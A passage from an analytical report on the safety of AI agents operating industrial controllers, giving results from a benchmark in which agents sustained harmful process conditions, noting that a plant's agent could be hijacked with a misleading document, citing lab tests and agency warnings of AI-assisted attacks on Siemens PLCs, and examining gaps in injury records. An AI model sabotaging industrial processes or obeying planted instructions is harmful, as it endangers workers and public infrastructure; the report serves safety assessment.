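| Changed something that affects the process, but did not sustain the harm | 62 |
| Sustained the harmful condition | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31 per cent, and every combination of controller and process had at least one success. The 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time, about half an hour each.

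For a plant that installs its own agent, the more relevant success rate is probably 53 per cent, rather than the overall 31 per cent. The higher figure covers only the 142 runs that got past the first stage, of which 75 succeeded. Most of the failures came at that stage, before the agent could communicate properly with the controller. A plant's own agent has a working connection from the day it is installed, so an attacker who took it over, perhaps with a misleading document, would start past that stage. The comparison is rough, because the 142 runs may have involved the more capable models or the easier controllers.

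Once they had changed something relevant, agents with a fuller view of the process sustained the harm 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.2 per cent for agents with a narrower view. But an honest agent also needs good readings to avoid mistakes, so restricting what the agent can write seems a better protection than hiding the state of the plant from it.

The controllers in these tests were real, but the processes were simplified simulations, so the results do not show whether a working plant's safety system would have prevented the harm. In tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen, by contrast, the agents moved physical equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. The models got from a breach at the edge of the network to an industrial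 control network in just over 16 minutes.

Booz Allen sells AI security products, so it benefits from alarming results, though that doesn't make them wrong. Eight successes are also a small sample. If the scenarios were eight independent trials, a true success rate of about 70 per cent would still produce eight successes about one time in 17. A 70 per cent rate would be more than twice the overall rate in PLCBench, but the tasks and models were different, so the two figures do not show that agents improved between August and October.

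Attackers are already using AI against real controllers, though apparently to assist the people directing the attacks. On 19 August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, which are common in water, energy, food and manufacturing plants. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that the attackers' tools could read and change the controllers' memory and programs. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption. They also warned of possible safety incidents and equipment damage, but the article reports no case of either from this activity.

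The agencies advised plants to keep controllers off the internet, restrict access to authorised engineering workstations and separate the control network from the business network. They also warned that contractors may have remote access that exposes a controller without the owner realising it. A supplier that runs an AI agent for a plant over a remote connection would create the same kind of exposure.

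### What the records leave out

An accident caused by an AI agent could easily enter the official records without any mention of AI. On OSHA's Form 301, the standard American injury report, the employer describes what the employee was doing, what happened, what the injury was and which object or substance caused it. The form has no question about what started the machine or whether software sent the command. The employer can add this information but may not have it. If pump B's shaft injured the fitter, the employer might accurately report only that the pump started during a seal replacement and that the fitter had not locked it out.

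Even investigators of deaths leave out basic facts. Bulzacchelli and colleagues found that a quarter of the incident summaries they read did not make clear whether anyone had tried to lock out the machine, and that the summaries gave no occupation for 44 per cent of the victims. The researchers could find these incidents only because officials had entered "lockout" as a keyword. Counting accidents involving AI agents will also require officials to enter a keyword for them. The categories in the 2024 death figures separate maintenance from normal operation, but do not show whether a person, an ordinary controller or an AI agent started the equipment.

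Injury records leave out many workplaces. American companies with ten or fewer employees generally do not have to keep injury forms, though they must still report deaths and the most serious injuries. According to the National Safety Council's *Occupational Profile*, most of the non-fatal data exclude the self-employed, unpaid family workers and government employees. The exclusion of government employees matters here because local governments own many American waterworks, where an agent might well control pumps. The council also warns against comparing recent figures with earlier ones, because the official classification has changed. If recorded machine accidents rose after plants adopted agents, it could therefore be hard to tell a real increase from an effect of the new classification.

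The CSB investigates in much more depth, but it covers only accidental chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. Its four volumes of short incident reports cover 81 serious incidents and 16 deaths, according to Chemical Processing. They would not include a fitter who lost her fingers in a drained and cleaned pump, because no chemical would have been released.

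Near misses are the largest omission from incident records. Suppose an agent sometimes starts a pump that is under repair, and one time in 20 a worker has her hands in it. For every injury there would be 19 wrong starts that hurt nobody and required no injury form. A plant could have a dozen of these before its first injury and regard its agent as perfectly safe.

Few agents have had the chance to cause an accident. If 100 plants each let an agent operate equipment for a year, and each agent causes a serious accident once in 50 years on average, the expected number of accidents is two, but there is about a 14 per cent chance of none. A first year without accidents would therefore be weak evidence that the agents are safe.

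Plants may also lack the data to recognise an agent's mistake afterwards. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is adopting AI faster than it is extending security monitoring to its control systems. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but the concern is reasonable, especially where the agent and the operators share a login.

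Three additions to an accident form would fix much of this: who or what sent the last command, what the screen showed at the time, and what someone found at the equipment. These correspond to the commanded, indicated and physical states, and a plant that keeps separate logs for its agent could fill in the first two within minutes. Plants could also collect the commands that their pre-execution checks reject. Many may be harmless attempts to find the limits, as in the Korean air-handling plant, but an engineer could pick out each month the ones that would have moved a machine under repair.
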